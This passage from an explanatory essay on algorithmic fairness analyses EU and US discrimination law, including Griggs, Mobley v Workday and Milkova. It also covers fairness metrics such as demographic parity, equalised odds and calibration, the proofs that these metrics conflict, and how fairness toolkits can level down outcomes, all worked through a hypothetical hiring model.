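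*YS v NK* (2020) concerned an alleged statistical gap that disadvantaged the better-off group. An Austrian law withheld part of the largest pensions promised by state-controlled companies, and a retired man argued that it mostly affected men. Advocate General Juliane Kokott linked this to men's existing advantage in pay, and suggested that a measure needs less justification if it does not deepen an existing disadvantage. The Court did not adopt that condition and held that the law needed an objective justification if it affected a considerably higher percentage of men. But it accepted that securing pension funding and narrowing the gap between pensions could be legitimate aims. Existing inequality can therefore affect whether a measure is justified. An employer whose model rejects a disadvantaged minority can't claim to be narrowing a gap.

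### Griggs and the four-fifths guideline

American courts also consider where a disparity comes from. The employer in *Griggs*, Duke Power, was a North Carolina electricity company that had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made this illegal, the company began requiring applicants for better jobs to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, but only 12% of Black men had. It connected this gap to segregated schooling. It also noted that workers without diplomas who had been hired before the rule did the jobs well.

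The four-fifths guideline, which the EEOC has now voted to rescind, gave American employers a numerical threshold. In the hiring example, four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so the employer would need to invite 48 people from group B instead of 30. The ratio of 0.5 is far below the guideline, and with 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce such a large gap much less than once in 10,000 times. If each group had 10 applicants and the employer invited 6 from group A and 3 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.5, but chance could easily explain the gap. Agencies applying the guidelines were therefore supposed to consider sample size and to treat the rule as a guide to enforcement rather than a definition of discrimination.

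A European court would probably also consider the gap large enough to shift the burden of proof. It is much wider than the one in *Seymour-Smith*, and the judges might examine it more closely if group B already faced discrimination at work. The two approaches differ more over small gaps. The ratio of 0.89 in *Seymour-Smith* would normally pass the four-fifths guideline, however long it lasted. But the guidelines allowed agencies to pursue smaller differences that were statistically and practically significant.

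### Why a program can't apply the European test

Wachter and colleagues conclude that this test cannot and should not be automated. It requires decisions about how far a practice reaches, which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, how large a gap matters and what evidence to admit. European courts consider these questions together on the facts of each case, and national courts may answer them differently. Wachter and colleagues call this contextual equality and regard it as a deliberate feature of the law. They argue that a developer who writes a threshold into a program takes over a decision that only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make.

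The paper is right about the final legal decision, but an employer can still use a threshold to decide which models to investigate. It might investigate every model with a ratio below 0.9, for example, without assuming that a model at 0.91 is lawful. The paper acknowledges that the law's flexibility also has a drawback, because when no metric is standard, a company can choose whichever one makes its model look best.

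### Conditional demographic disparity

Their proposal is to have software produce standard evidence for judges to interpret. The measure they recommend, conditional demographic disparity, compares a protected group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit, among applicants who have something else in common. They write the disparity as

D<sub>R</sub> > A<sub>R</sub>.

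Here R is the shared attribute, such as the department people applied to. Among people who share it, D<sub>R</sub> is the protected group's share of those who are disadvantaged, and A<sub>R</sub> is its share of those who are advantaged (the letter A does not refer to group A).

Suppose the 200 applications in the hiring example went to two departments, sales and accounts.

| Department | Group | Applicants | Invited | Rejected |
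|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | A | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Sales | B | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Accounts | A | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Accounts | B | 80 | 16 | 64 |

Across the company, group B makes up 64% of rejected applicants (70 of 110) and 33% of invited ones (30 of 90), a large disparity. Within each department, group B's share of rejected applicants equals its share of invited ones, at 20% in sales (6 of 30 and 14 of 70) and 80% in accounts. Each department invites the two groups at the same rate, 70% in sales and 20% in accounts, so the conditional disparity is zero. If sales had instead invited 60 people from A and 10 from B, group B would have made up 33% of the department's rejected applicants and 14% of its invited ones, and the measure would have shown a disparity within sales.

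Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. In data from six departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. Averaging the figures across departments, with larger departments counting for more, changed women's shares to 40% of the rejected applicants and 42% of the admitted ones. The apparent bias disappeared because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

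### A conditioning variable is a hidden justification

Conditioning on the department assumes that the choice of department is a legitimate reason for unequal results, which may be wrong. For example, the employer may fill its sales jobs through personal contacts of the current staff, most of whom belong to group A, so few people from group B hear about the vacancies. The conditional figure then removes the effect of word-of-mouth recruitment, which may be what the claimant should be challenging. "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" (1975) similarly argues that upbringing and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, so the absence of bias in admissions did not mean that women had the same chances as men.

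In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, conditioning on working hours would have removed the claim, because the store treated part-time men and part-time women alike. The hiring model can pass in a similar way, because there is no disparity within either of its score bands. Any model that applies one cut-off to everybody would pass if its own score were an acceptable condition.

The choice of variables also affects who has to prove what. If the claimant's first statistic controls for department, experience and qualifications, the disparity may disappear before the employer has to justify any of them. A court can avoid this by starting with the overall disparity and making the employer justify each variable it wants to add.

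Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of variables to the courts and warn that their measure can't show whether a disparity is illegal. They also advise against searching every combination of attributes, since some small groups will show a gap by chance. An employer can use the measure to locate a disparity and decide whether to examine the model or its own recruitment. The danger is that a company will publish only the conditional figure and call the model fair.

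### Is accuracy a defence?

Employers often justify a model by saying that it is accurate. According to the records, the hiring model decides correctly for 160 of the 200 applicants, an accuracy of 80%. That is some evidence that the model is an appropriate way to find good workers, provided that the records are free of measurement bias.

Accuracy also doesn't prove that the model is necessary, just as a link between height and strength doesn't prove that a police force needs a height rule. Duke Power said that its requirements would generally improve the quality of its workforce, but the Supreme Court asked how they related to the jobs. An employer therefore needs to show what the model measures, why the job requires it, and why the employer could not get similar results with a smaller disparity.

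### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under both EU law and Title VII, a less discriminatory alternative can count against an employer. The argument that one was available is stronger for software, because many models can be equally accurate on the same records while using different features and weights and making mistakes about different people.

Suppose the employer trains a second model that gives less weight to unbroken employment and more to a sample of work.

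| Model | Invited from A | Invited from B | Qualified people invited | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 72 | 160 |
| Alternative | 52 | 38 | 72 | 160 |

The second model invites as many people as the original, and as many of them are recorded as qualified. But the ratio of invitation rates rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so an employer that kept the original would find it hard to argue that the wider gap is necessary.

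An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity may not exist. If a model matched the records perfectly, any equally accurate model would make the same decisions, and the gap would equal the recorded difference between 56% and 38%. An alternative is more likely to exist when the current model makes many mistakes. Engineers also need to check the alternative on fresh data, because a model chosen from thousands of candidates may have a small disparity only by chance.

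A rejected applicant can hardly run this search, since she has neither the data nor the model. The computer scientist Emily Black and several co-authors argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search themselves. American lenders already did a version of this because financial regulators expected it.

### What American lenders do

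*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) studies these lenders through interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated team that monitored compliance, and almost all said their firm was expected to test its models. They attributed this mainly to regular inspections by regulators rather than to the risk of being sued. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

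The searches were often weak. Most firms removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the disparity had shrunk. This method can easily fail if there are proxies among the remaining inputs. A few firms compared thousands of candidate models and chose the least discriminatory one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

Other firms would accept no loss of performance. One participant said that modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrained it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. A firm that tolerates this loss for convenience can't convincingly argue that it is too large to accept for the sake of fairness.

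Some lenders also justified disparities by pointing to past defaults. One firm considered the risk of discrimination low if a model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers matched the historical rates. This is a form of the accuracy defence and has the same weakness. Past defaults may reflect the worse terms on which some people borrowed, and matching them does not rule out an alternative.

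Many firms kept race data from the people who built the models because they feared that using it would be disparate treatment. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the results that showed what was wrong with it. A team working this way is unlikely to find the best alternative.

The study did not cover small lenders, and people may describe their own compliance work favourably. Its findings also date from before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. The firms did more than companies outside the fair lending laws usually do, but much of their effort went into documents to satisfy inspectors. Firms have less reason to produce even those documents when there is less inspection.

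### Mobley v Workday

Employers do not face inspections like these, so hiring models reach the courts mainly when applicants sue. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under California law can go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

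The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 it preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, which let other applicants join, and more than 15,000 have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November to break up this group and to refuse separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

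Workday disputes almost every step of the disparate-impact claim. It says there is no single practice, because the case involves three features, built by two companies, which each employer switches on and configures for itself. It says recruiters made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

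The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs fail, with or without software. Similar stories of rejection are therefore little evidence of whether a feature widens the gap between groups. Testing that would mean comparing success rates by age, race or sex with the feature on and off. But Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had to hand over does not include it.

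### Measuring a gap requires sensitive data

Every statistic in this section requires knowing who belongs to which group. Except for mortgages, American lenders usually do not ask borrowers their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Black and colleagues found that regulators' acceptance of this method gave firms a reason not to collect data on race directly. Firms had no comparable method for disability and many other characteristics, and mostly tested for disparities by race and sex.

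EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which companies may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can usually test for discrimination by sex or age more easily. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, who could process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

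An amendment in force since July 2026 extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The use of the data must still be strictly necessary. An organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The same amendment postponed to December 2027 the duty of hiring-software providers to examine their data for bias, so for now the Act makes this examination optional.

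The exception also offers limited help to a rejected applicant. It does not require anyone to disclose their ethnic origin, and it bars companies from passing the sensitive data to other parties. She still depends on what the employer chooses to reveal, or on persuading a court, as in *Meister*, to hold the employer's silence against it.

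## Which fairness metrics fit which conception of equality?

An employer that knows each applicant's group still has to choose what to compare across groups. It could compare how often it invites applicants, how often it overlooks qualified ones, or how well a high score predicts that someone can do the job. In the hiring example, these comparisons give conflicting results, and because the groups' base rates differ, no change to the model could equalize all three measures across the groups.

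### Four metrics for one model

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group and S is the score. Y = 1 means the records list the applicant as qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the employer invites the applicant to interview.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same invitation rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The employer invites 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the model fails.

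Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two alternatives in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of an invitation in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

This chance, the true positive rate, is 86% in group A (48 of 56) and 63% in group B (24 of 38), so the model fails here too.

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified people. For both y = 1 and y = 0,

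P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B).

The false positive rate, which is an unqualified applicant's chance of being invited, is 27% in group A (12 of 44) and 10% in group B (6 of 62). Group A applicants therefore have an advantage whether or not they are qualified.

Calibration compares people with the same score and checks whether equal shares of them are qualified. For every score s,

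P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

The model passes because, in both groups, 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band are qualified. It also passes predictive parity, a related metric that covers only the people the employer invites.

| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants invited | 60% | 30% | No |
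| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants invited | 86% | 63% | No |
| Equalised odds | Shares of qualified and unqualified applicants invited | 86% and 27% | 63% and 10% | No |
| Calibration | Share qualified in the high and low bands | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |

### Why the metrics conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American criminal courts on their risk of reoffending, made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's error rates were unequal. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which is predictive parity.

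*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity would still have produced unequal error rates.

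Her argument works just as well for hiring. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the share of its invited applicants who are qualified. In a group of n people, the employer invites n × p × TPR qualified people. For each of them it also invites (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which is one in four when PPV is 80%. Dividing the number of unqualified people it invites by the n × (1 − p) unqualified people in the group gives

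FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is 56/44 × 20/80 × 48/56, or 27%, for group A and 38/62 × 20/80 × 24/38, or 10%, for group B. Suppose a better model identified 86% of group B's qualified applicants, the same share as in group A, and kept PPV at 80%. Group B's false positive rate would rise to 13%, still only about half of group A's. Since PPV and the true positive rate would then be the same for both groups, the remaining gap would come from their different base rates.

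At about the same time, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Its calibration condition is stricter, so that, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 must be qualified. The average score of qualified people must also be the same in each group, as must the average score of unqualified people.

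One equation shows why these conditions conflict. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If q is the average score of its qualified members and u that of its unqualified members, then

p = p × q + (1 − p) × u, so u/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p).

If q and u are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The one exception is a perfect model, where q = 1 and u = 0, so the left-hand side is 0/0 and no longer restricts p. In the hiring example, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two bands, q is 0.71 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

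Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. A human recruiter who rated applicants would face the same conflict, because the result doesn't depend on software.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a different reason. A group's invitation rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their invitation rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, so the employer is as likely to invite an unqualified person as a qualified one. Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity, because it would invite 56% of group A and 38% of group B.

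An employer that has only the two score bands therefore has to choose. The table shows one way to meet each metric. Where the employer invites only part of a band, it draws lots.

| Aim | Invited from A | Invited from B | Qualified people invited | Share of invited people who are qualified (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 30 | 72 | 80%, 80% |
| Demographic parity | 45 | 45 | 63 | 80%, 60% |
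| Equal opportunity | 60 | 73 | 81 | 80%, 45% |
| Equalised odds | 48 | 39 | 64 | 80%, 66% |

Equal opportunity changes the result most for group B. The original model misses 14 of group B's qualified applicants, and only one in five people in the group's low band is qualified, so the employer has to invite 43 low scorers to find about nine of them. Under equalised odds, the employer turns away 12 of group A's high scorers at random and invites nine of group B's low scorers. In all three alternatives, invited applicants from group B are less likely to be qualified than those from group A.

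### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

The proofs show that an employer must choose between metrics, but not which one to choose. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) offers a legal basis for the choice. It classifies a metric as bias-preserving if a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would always satisfy it, and as bias-transforming if such a model might not.

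A perfect model in the hiring example would fail demographic parity but would satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration whether or not the managers who made the records had underrated group B.

Wachter and colleagues apply this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey and classify 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven of these, including every metric that compares error rates, are bias-preserving unconditionally. The other two are fairness through unawareness and a similar rule against changing a decision when only the protected characteristic changes. A perfect model meets these two only if it can predict perfectly without using the characteristic. The seven bias-transforming metrics include demographic parity, its conditional version, and individual and counterfactual fairness.

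The paper opens with the algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting A-levels. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used each school's past results to adjust its pupils' grades. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results could not get the marks they deserved, which particularly affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. The algorithm reproduced earlier results much as its designers intended.

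Wachter and colleagues associate bias-preserving metrics with formal equality because these metrics treat the existing distribution of labels as a neutral starting point. Equalised odds, for example, is conditional demographic parity with the label as the condition. Conditioning on any variable treats group differences in that variable as justified, so equalised odds treats differences in the label as justified before anyone has shown that they are. Bias-transforming metrics require someone to decide which differences between groups are acceptable. Wachter and colleagues think this fits substantive equality better, because substantive equality does not assume that groups start from equal positions.

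They also argue that bias-preserving metrics are risky under the law on indirect discrimination. An accurate model that satisfies such a metric will tend to repeat old disparities, so a claimant could raise a presumption of discrimination by showing that those disparities existed in the field. The employer would then have to show that its approach was necessary, which would be difficult if a bias-transforming metric could achieve the same aim with less harm. They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people wherever the law aims for substantive equality and the field has a history of unjustified inequality. They recommend using both kinds of metric to test a model.

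This legal argument goes too far in two places. First, claimants challenge a particular practice, so a court may well want evidence about the employer's own model rather than the history of recruitment. Second, an alternative must also achieve the employer's aim. In the hiring example, demographic parity would mean inviting 63 qualified people instead of 72, according to the records, and the employer would certainly point this out. The employer's case would be weaker if the claimant could show that the records underrate group B.

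### Can parity be unfair and error rates substantive?

The distinction helps uncover hidden assumptions, but it doesn't sort metrics neatly into substantive and formal equality. "Bias-transforming" covers every metric that a perfect model might fail. A rule that the employer must invite twice as many people from group A as from group B would count as bias-transforming, even though the original model already satisfies it.

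Demographic parity allows careless selection. The employer could choose 45 of group A's high scorers and pick 45 people from group B at random. Both groups would have an invitation rate of 45%, but about 36 of those invited from group A would be qualified and only 17 from group B. Qualified people in group B would gain little from this, and their interviewers might conclude that the group was less able. Hardt and colleagues, who credit the objection to earlier work by Dwork and others, point out that this can happen without ill will if a company has very little data on one group.

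Error-rate metrics can serve substantive equality when the labels are sound. Suppose the employer replaces managers' ratings with a fair work test, and the model still finds 86% of the good applicants in group A but only 63% of those in group B. The model may be relying on signs of ability that are common in group A's careers, such as unbroken employment. Equal opportunity would then require the employer to find more of group B's good applicants, either by collecting better information or by inviting many more people. Using the current scores, the employer would have to invite 73 people from group B, far more than demographic parity requires. A "bias-preserving" metric can therefore change more decisions than a "bias-transforming" one.

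Hardt and colleagues also argue that their equalised odds metric gives a company a reason to look for features that predict well in every group, because a more accurate model can satisfy it more easily. By contrast, a company can satisfy demographic parity without learning anything about the group it understands least.

Wachter and colleagues regard bias-preserving metrics as sufficient where the true labels are known exactly, as with a biopsy result, or where a court has already accepted the disparity. Exactly known labels are rare in hiring. An employer finds out how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have done, so it usually can't calculate a true positive rate for current applicants. It could hire some applicants at random and see how they do, but few employers would accept this. Demographic parity is easier to check because it requires only the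 decisions and the group data.

### Parity needs a claim about the cause of the gap

Anyone who treats demographic parity as a target rather than a warning sign has to explain why the groups should have equal rates. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines the best available explanation. It separates three things that other writers often merge: the potential people are born with, the abilities they have developed by the time they apply, and the measurements an employer can see. Schools, family income or discrimination can create differences between groups in the abilities they develop before applying, and biased ratings can create differences in how those abilities are measured.

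Under the resulting rule, a decision-maker should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or unjust circumstances. The rule covers both causes because people are not responsible for a manager's prejudice or for the schools near their home. In a lending example the paper borrows from Reuben Binns, women might have worse repayment records because lenders gave men more time to pay, or because more women were bringing up children alone. Only the first explanation involves measurement bias, but a woman could reasonably object to both.

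Not every difference in circumstances is unjust. Some philosophers think parents who read to their children at bedtime do nothing unfair, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures. Luck egalitarians, who hold that only people's own choices can justify inequality, are less willing to accept such advantages. Two employers with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions about parity if they hold different theories of justice.

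In the hiring example, managers' bias caused 12 points of the 18-point gap between the groups' base rates. If worse schools caused the other six, and the groups have the same potential, the rule supports parity. If something fair caused them, the employer should correct only for the 12 points caused by bias.

Hertweck and colleagues show that even this rule has exceptions. In one of their examples, pollution in poor neighbourhoods makes a severe congenital disorder more common among one group's children. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The higher rate is plainly unjust, but parity would mean withholding treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who does not.

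In the other example, rescue drones sent out after a flood save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city and is ten times as likely to be rescued as the group that lives mostly in the suburbs. Nobody has treated the suburban group unjustly, and its members may have preferred to live near each other. The paper still argues that fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, though it says this should be balanced against the total number of lives saved.

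The medical example works because healthy people are better off without the treatment. Most rejected job applicants would have liked an interview, so the example does little to weaken the case for parity in hiring. It matters more for loans, since a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off. The flood example is a less convincing argument for parity, as the paper partly concedes, because a rescue service that sent drones to the suburbs to equalise rates would let more people drown.

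European judges avoid much of this difficulty because they treat unequal rates only as evidence, which the employer can answer by justifying its practice. When an engineer builds demographic parity into a model, there is no later chance to justify unequal rates, so the claim about what causes them has to be right from the start.

### Three theories of equal opportunity

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) interpret fairness metrics using philosophers' competing theories of which causes of inequality are acceptable. They divide the influences on a person's prospects into circumstances, for which she is not responsible, and "effort", which covers everything for which she is responsible.

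Formal equality of opportunity means that positions are open to everyone and selectors consider only relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues equate it with removing the protected characteristic from the data. Formal equality permits a degree requirement even if prejudice has kept women out of universities.

John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity goes further. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. If F is the distribution of a benefit u, then for any two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e,

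F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e).

Luck egalitarians object that circumstances also affect effort. The economist John Roemer therefore compares each person's rank within their own group. Suppose one group consists of Alice, with five years of education, and Anna, with three, while another consists of Ben, with seven, and Bob, with five. On Rawls's view, as the paper formalises it, Alice should have the same prospects as Bob, because both have five years of education. On Roemer's view, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group.

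To connect these theories to a model, Heidari and colleagues define the benefit as what the model gives a person minus what she deserves. The metric then depends on how one measures desert:

- If people with the same label are equally deserving, fair equality of opportunity becomes equalised odds.
- If everyone is equally deserving, it becomes demographic parity.
- If the prediction itself measures desert and the true outcome is the benefit, luck egalitarianism becomes predictive parity.

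The paper gives an example where the last pairing makes sense, though it looks strange. Students on an online course decide when to take a difficult oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. A model uses their study habits to predict whether they would pass. If students from one group often fail after the model predicts a pass, they lose a year by relying on it, so they have good reason to want predictive parity.

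Job applicants are in a different position because they want the invitation, while the employer relies on the prediction. Roemer's idea of rank instead suggests inviting the same top share of each group, which produces demographic parity. Predictive parity means that the employer's invitations are equally reliable across groups, but it doesn't ensure that qualified people in group B have a fair chance of getting one.

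Another popular metric, equal accuracy, has a weakness under the same framework because it counts a mistake that helps an applicant the same as one that harms her. The hiring model passes because it makes 80 correct decisions in each group. But 12 of its 20 mistakes in group A give an unqualified person an interview, while 14 of its 20 mistakes in group B turn a qualified person away.

Wachter and colleagues link equalised odds to formal equality, while Heidari and colleagues link it to Rawls's more demanding ideal. The disagreement is about the label used to measure desert. The Rawlsian interpretation requires that circumstances have not affected this label, and Heidari and colleagues warn that it may reflect past injustice. If group B had worse schools, "qualified on record" partly measures schooling, and equalised odds no longer gives equally talented people equal prospects. In *Fairness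 as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich also use these theories to classify metrics, and interpret the impossibility results as a conflict between values.

None of these metrics fits transformative equality, because even a "bias-transforming" metric changes only who gets the existing jobs. Whether a metric fits formal or substantive equality depends on whether the assumption behind it is true.

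| Metric | Assumption about the status quo | Conception served |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and predictive parity | The labels are a fair record, and differences between groups may carry over into decisions | Formal |
| Equal accuracy | The labels are a fair record, and helpful and harmful mistakes count the same | Formal, and only weakly |
| Equalised odds | The labels are a fair record, and people with the same label deserve the same chances | Formal; also substantive if the labels are sound and the model serves one group worse |
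| Equal opportunity | The labels are a fair record of who is qualified, and only qualified people have a claim to equal chances | Formal; also substantive if the labels are sound and the model overlooks one group's ability |
| Conditional demographic parity | Differences in the chosen condition are acceptable, and other gaps are not | Formal or substantive, depending on the condition |
| Demographic parity | The gap comes from measurement bias or from injustice that the decision-maker should offset | Substantive, if the claim is true and selection within each group is careful |

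## Does equalising a metric make disadvantaged people better off?

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has good grounds for demographic parity, because worse schools and biased managers explain the whole gap between the groups. The metric requires equal invitation rates but doesn't specify the rate. The employer can therefore satisfy it either by inviting more people from group B or by inviting fewer from group A, even though redistribution aims to improve the position of the group that starts worse off.

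### Three routes to parity

The original model invites 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. If the employer can hold more interviews, it can also invite 30 of group B's low scorers. According to the records, six of them are qualified, so the number of qualified people invited rises from 72 to 78.

The employer could instead level down by turning away 30 of group A's high scorers at random. It would then invite 30 people from each group, but 24 qualified people would lose an interview and nobody would gain one.

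If the employer has exactly 90 interview places, it can split them equally, so that 15 high scorers from group A lose their places to 15 low scorers from group B.

| Route | Invited from A | Invited from B | Qualified people invited | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 30 | 72 | 160 |
| Invite 30 more from B | 60 | 60 | 78 | 142 |
| Invite 30 fewer from A | 30 | 30 | 48 | 142 |
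| Split the 90 places | 45 | 45 | 63 | 142 |

Each of the three routes eliminates the gap in invitation rates and leaves 142 of 200 decisions correct. If an engineer reported only fairness and accuracy, readers could not tell whether the employer had added 30 interviews or cancelled 30.

### Why fair-ml techniques level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fair machine learning techniques level down by default. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the metric. Changing the predictions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain people with such predictions.

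Suppose a finer score shows that, among group A's high scorers, the 15 people nearest the threshold have a 60% chance of being qualified and the next 15 have an 80% chance. Among group B's low scorers, the nearest 15 have a 40% chance and the next 15 have a 20% chance. Inviting all 30 from group B adds 9 correct decisions and 21 mistakes, so the total number of correct decisions falls from 160 to 148. Turning away all 30 from group A also gives 148, while changing only the nearest 15 in each group gives 154. Software that maximises accuracy while inviting equal numbers will therefore choose 45 people from each group, even if the employer has room for 120 interviews.

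With only 90 places, that choice redistributes interviews from group A to group B. With 120 places, the 15 people from group A lose their interviews without helping group B, because the employer could have invited the extra people from group B anyway. The software does not distinguish these situations unless somebody enters the number of places.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult census data with a slightly more flexible model, and enforced three metrics in turn. Each time, the rate on the chosen metric rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. An AI Fairness 360 example using German credit data followed the same pattern. The standard reports gave only the gap between the groups, so a user could not have seen that the better-off group's rate had fallen.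 These demonstrations used two old datasets and don't establish how often companies level down in practice. But the explanation is general, and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved in 2017 that for a well-calibrated model, moving both groups towards each other is the most accurate way to reach parity.

Some fairness methods have worse results than levelling down, because performance falls for disadvantaged groups too. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study by Dominik Zietlow and others of fairness methods for image recognition. Most of these methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

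The harm is clearest in medicine. A model that predicts lung cancer might miss more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cases but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when lowering the threshold further would cause too many false alarms, the hospital could close it only by missing more cancers in white patients. This would equalise the metric without improving any Black patient's health.

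### Minimum rates for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the demand for equal rates with a "minimum rate constraint", which sets a minimum rate for each group. An engineer might require the cancer model to find at least 85% of cases in every group. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help satisfy this constraint, so there is no reason to lower it unless raising the other group's rate depends on it.

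This method enforces the minimum by adjusting each group's threshold separately, which raises its own legal questions. On the Adult data, standard demographic parity raised the rate of positive decisions for women and lowered it for men. Setting a minimum rate could raise women's rate to the same level as standard parity did without changing men's, or raise it to men's original rate. Full parity by this method reduced accuracy more, because it required changing decisions that the model had made with higher confidence.

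In the hiring example, a minimum of 45% would mean inviting 60 people from group A and 45 from group B. The employer would hold 105 interviews and see 75 qualified people, but the groups' rates would still differ. Anyone who cares about the gap itself, as Fredman does, will find this incomplete. A minimum of 60% would close the gap but require 15 more interviews.

The method does not determine what the minimum should be. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people then have to discuss how much harm is acceptable in a particular setting. The method also can't increase the number of places. If the employer has only 90, a minimum of 45% for each group gives each group 45 places, the same result as demographic parity.

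### The duty to level up in EU law

In *Milkova* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar choice of remedy. Petya Milkova, a civil servant with a mental illness, worked for a Bulgarian privatisation agency that abolished her post when it cut its staff from 105 to 65. Bulgarian law required employers to get permission from the labour inspectorate before dismissing employees with certain illnesses, but it gave no such protection to civil servants, even in the same agency.

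The Court left it to the Bulgarian judges to decide whether civil servants had equivalent protection elsewhere in the law, or whether the difference was justified. If neither was true, civil servants had to receive the protection that employees already had. Under the Court's settled rule, the disadvantaged group must get the favoured group's advantages until new measures restore equal treatment. The rule applies only where there is "a valid point of reference", which here was the treatment of employees.

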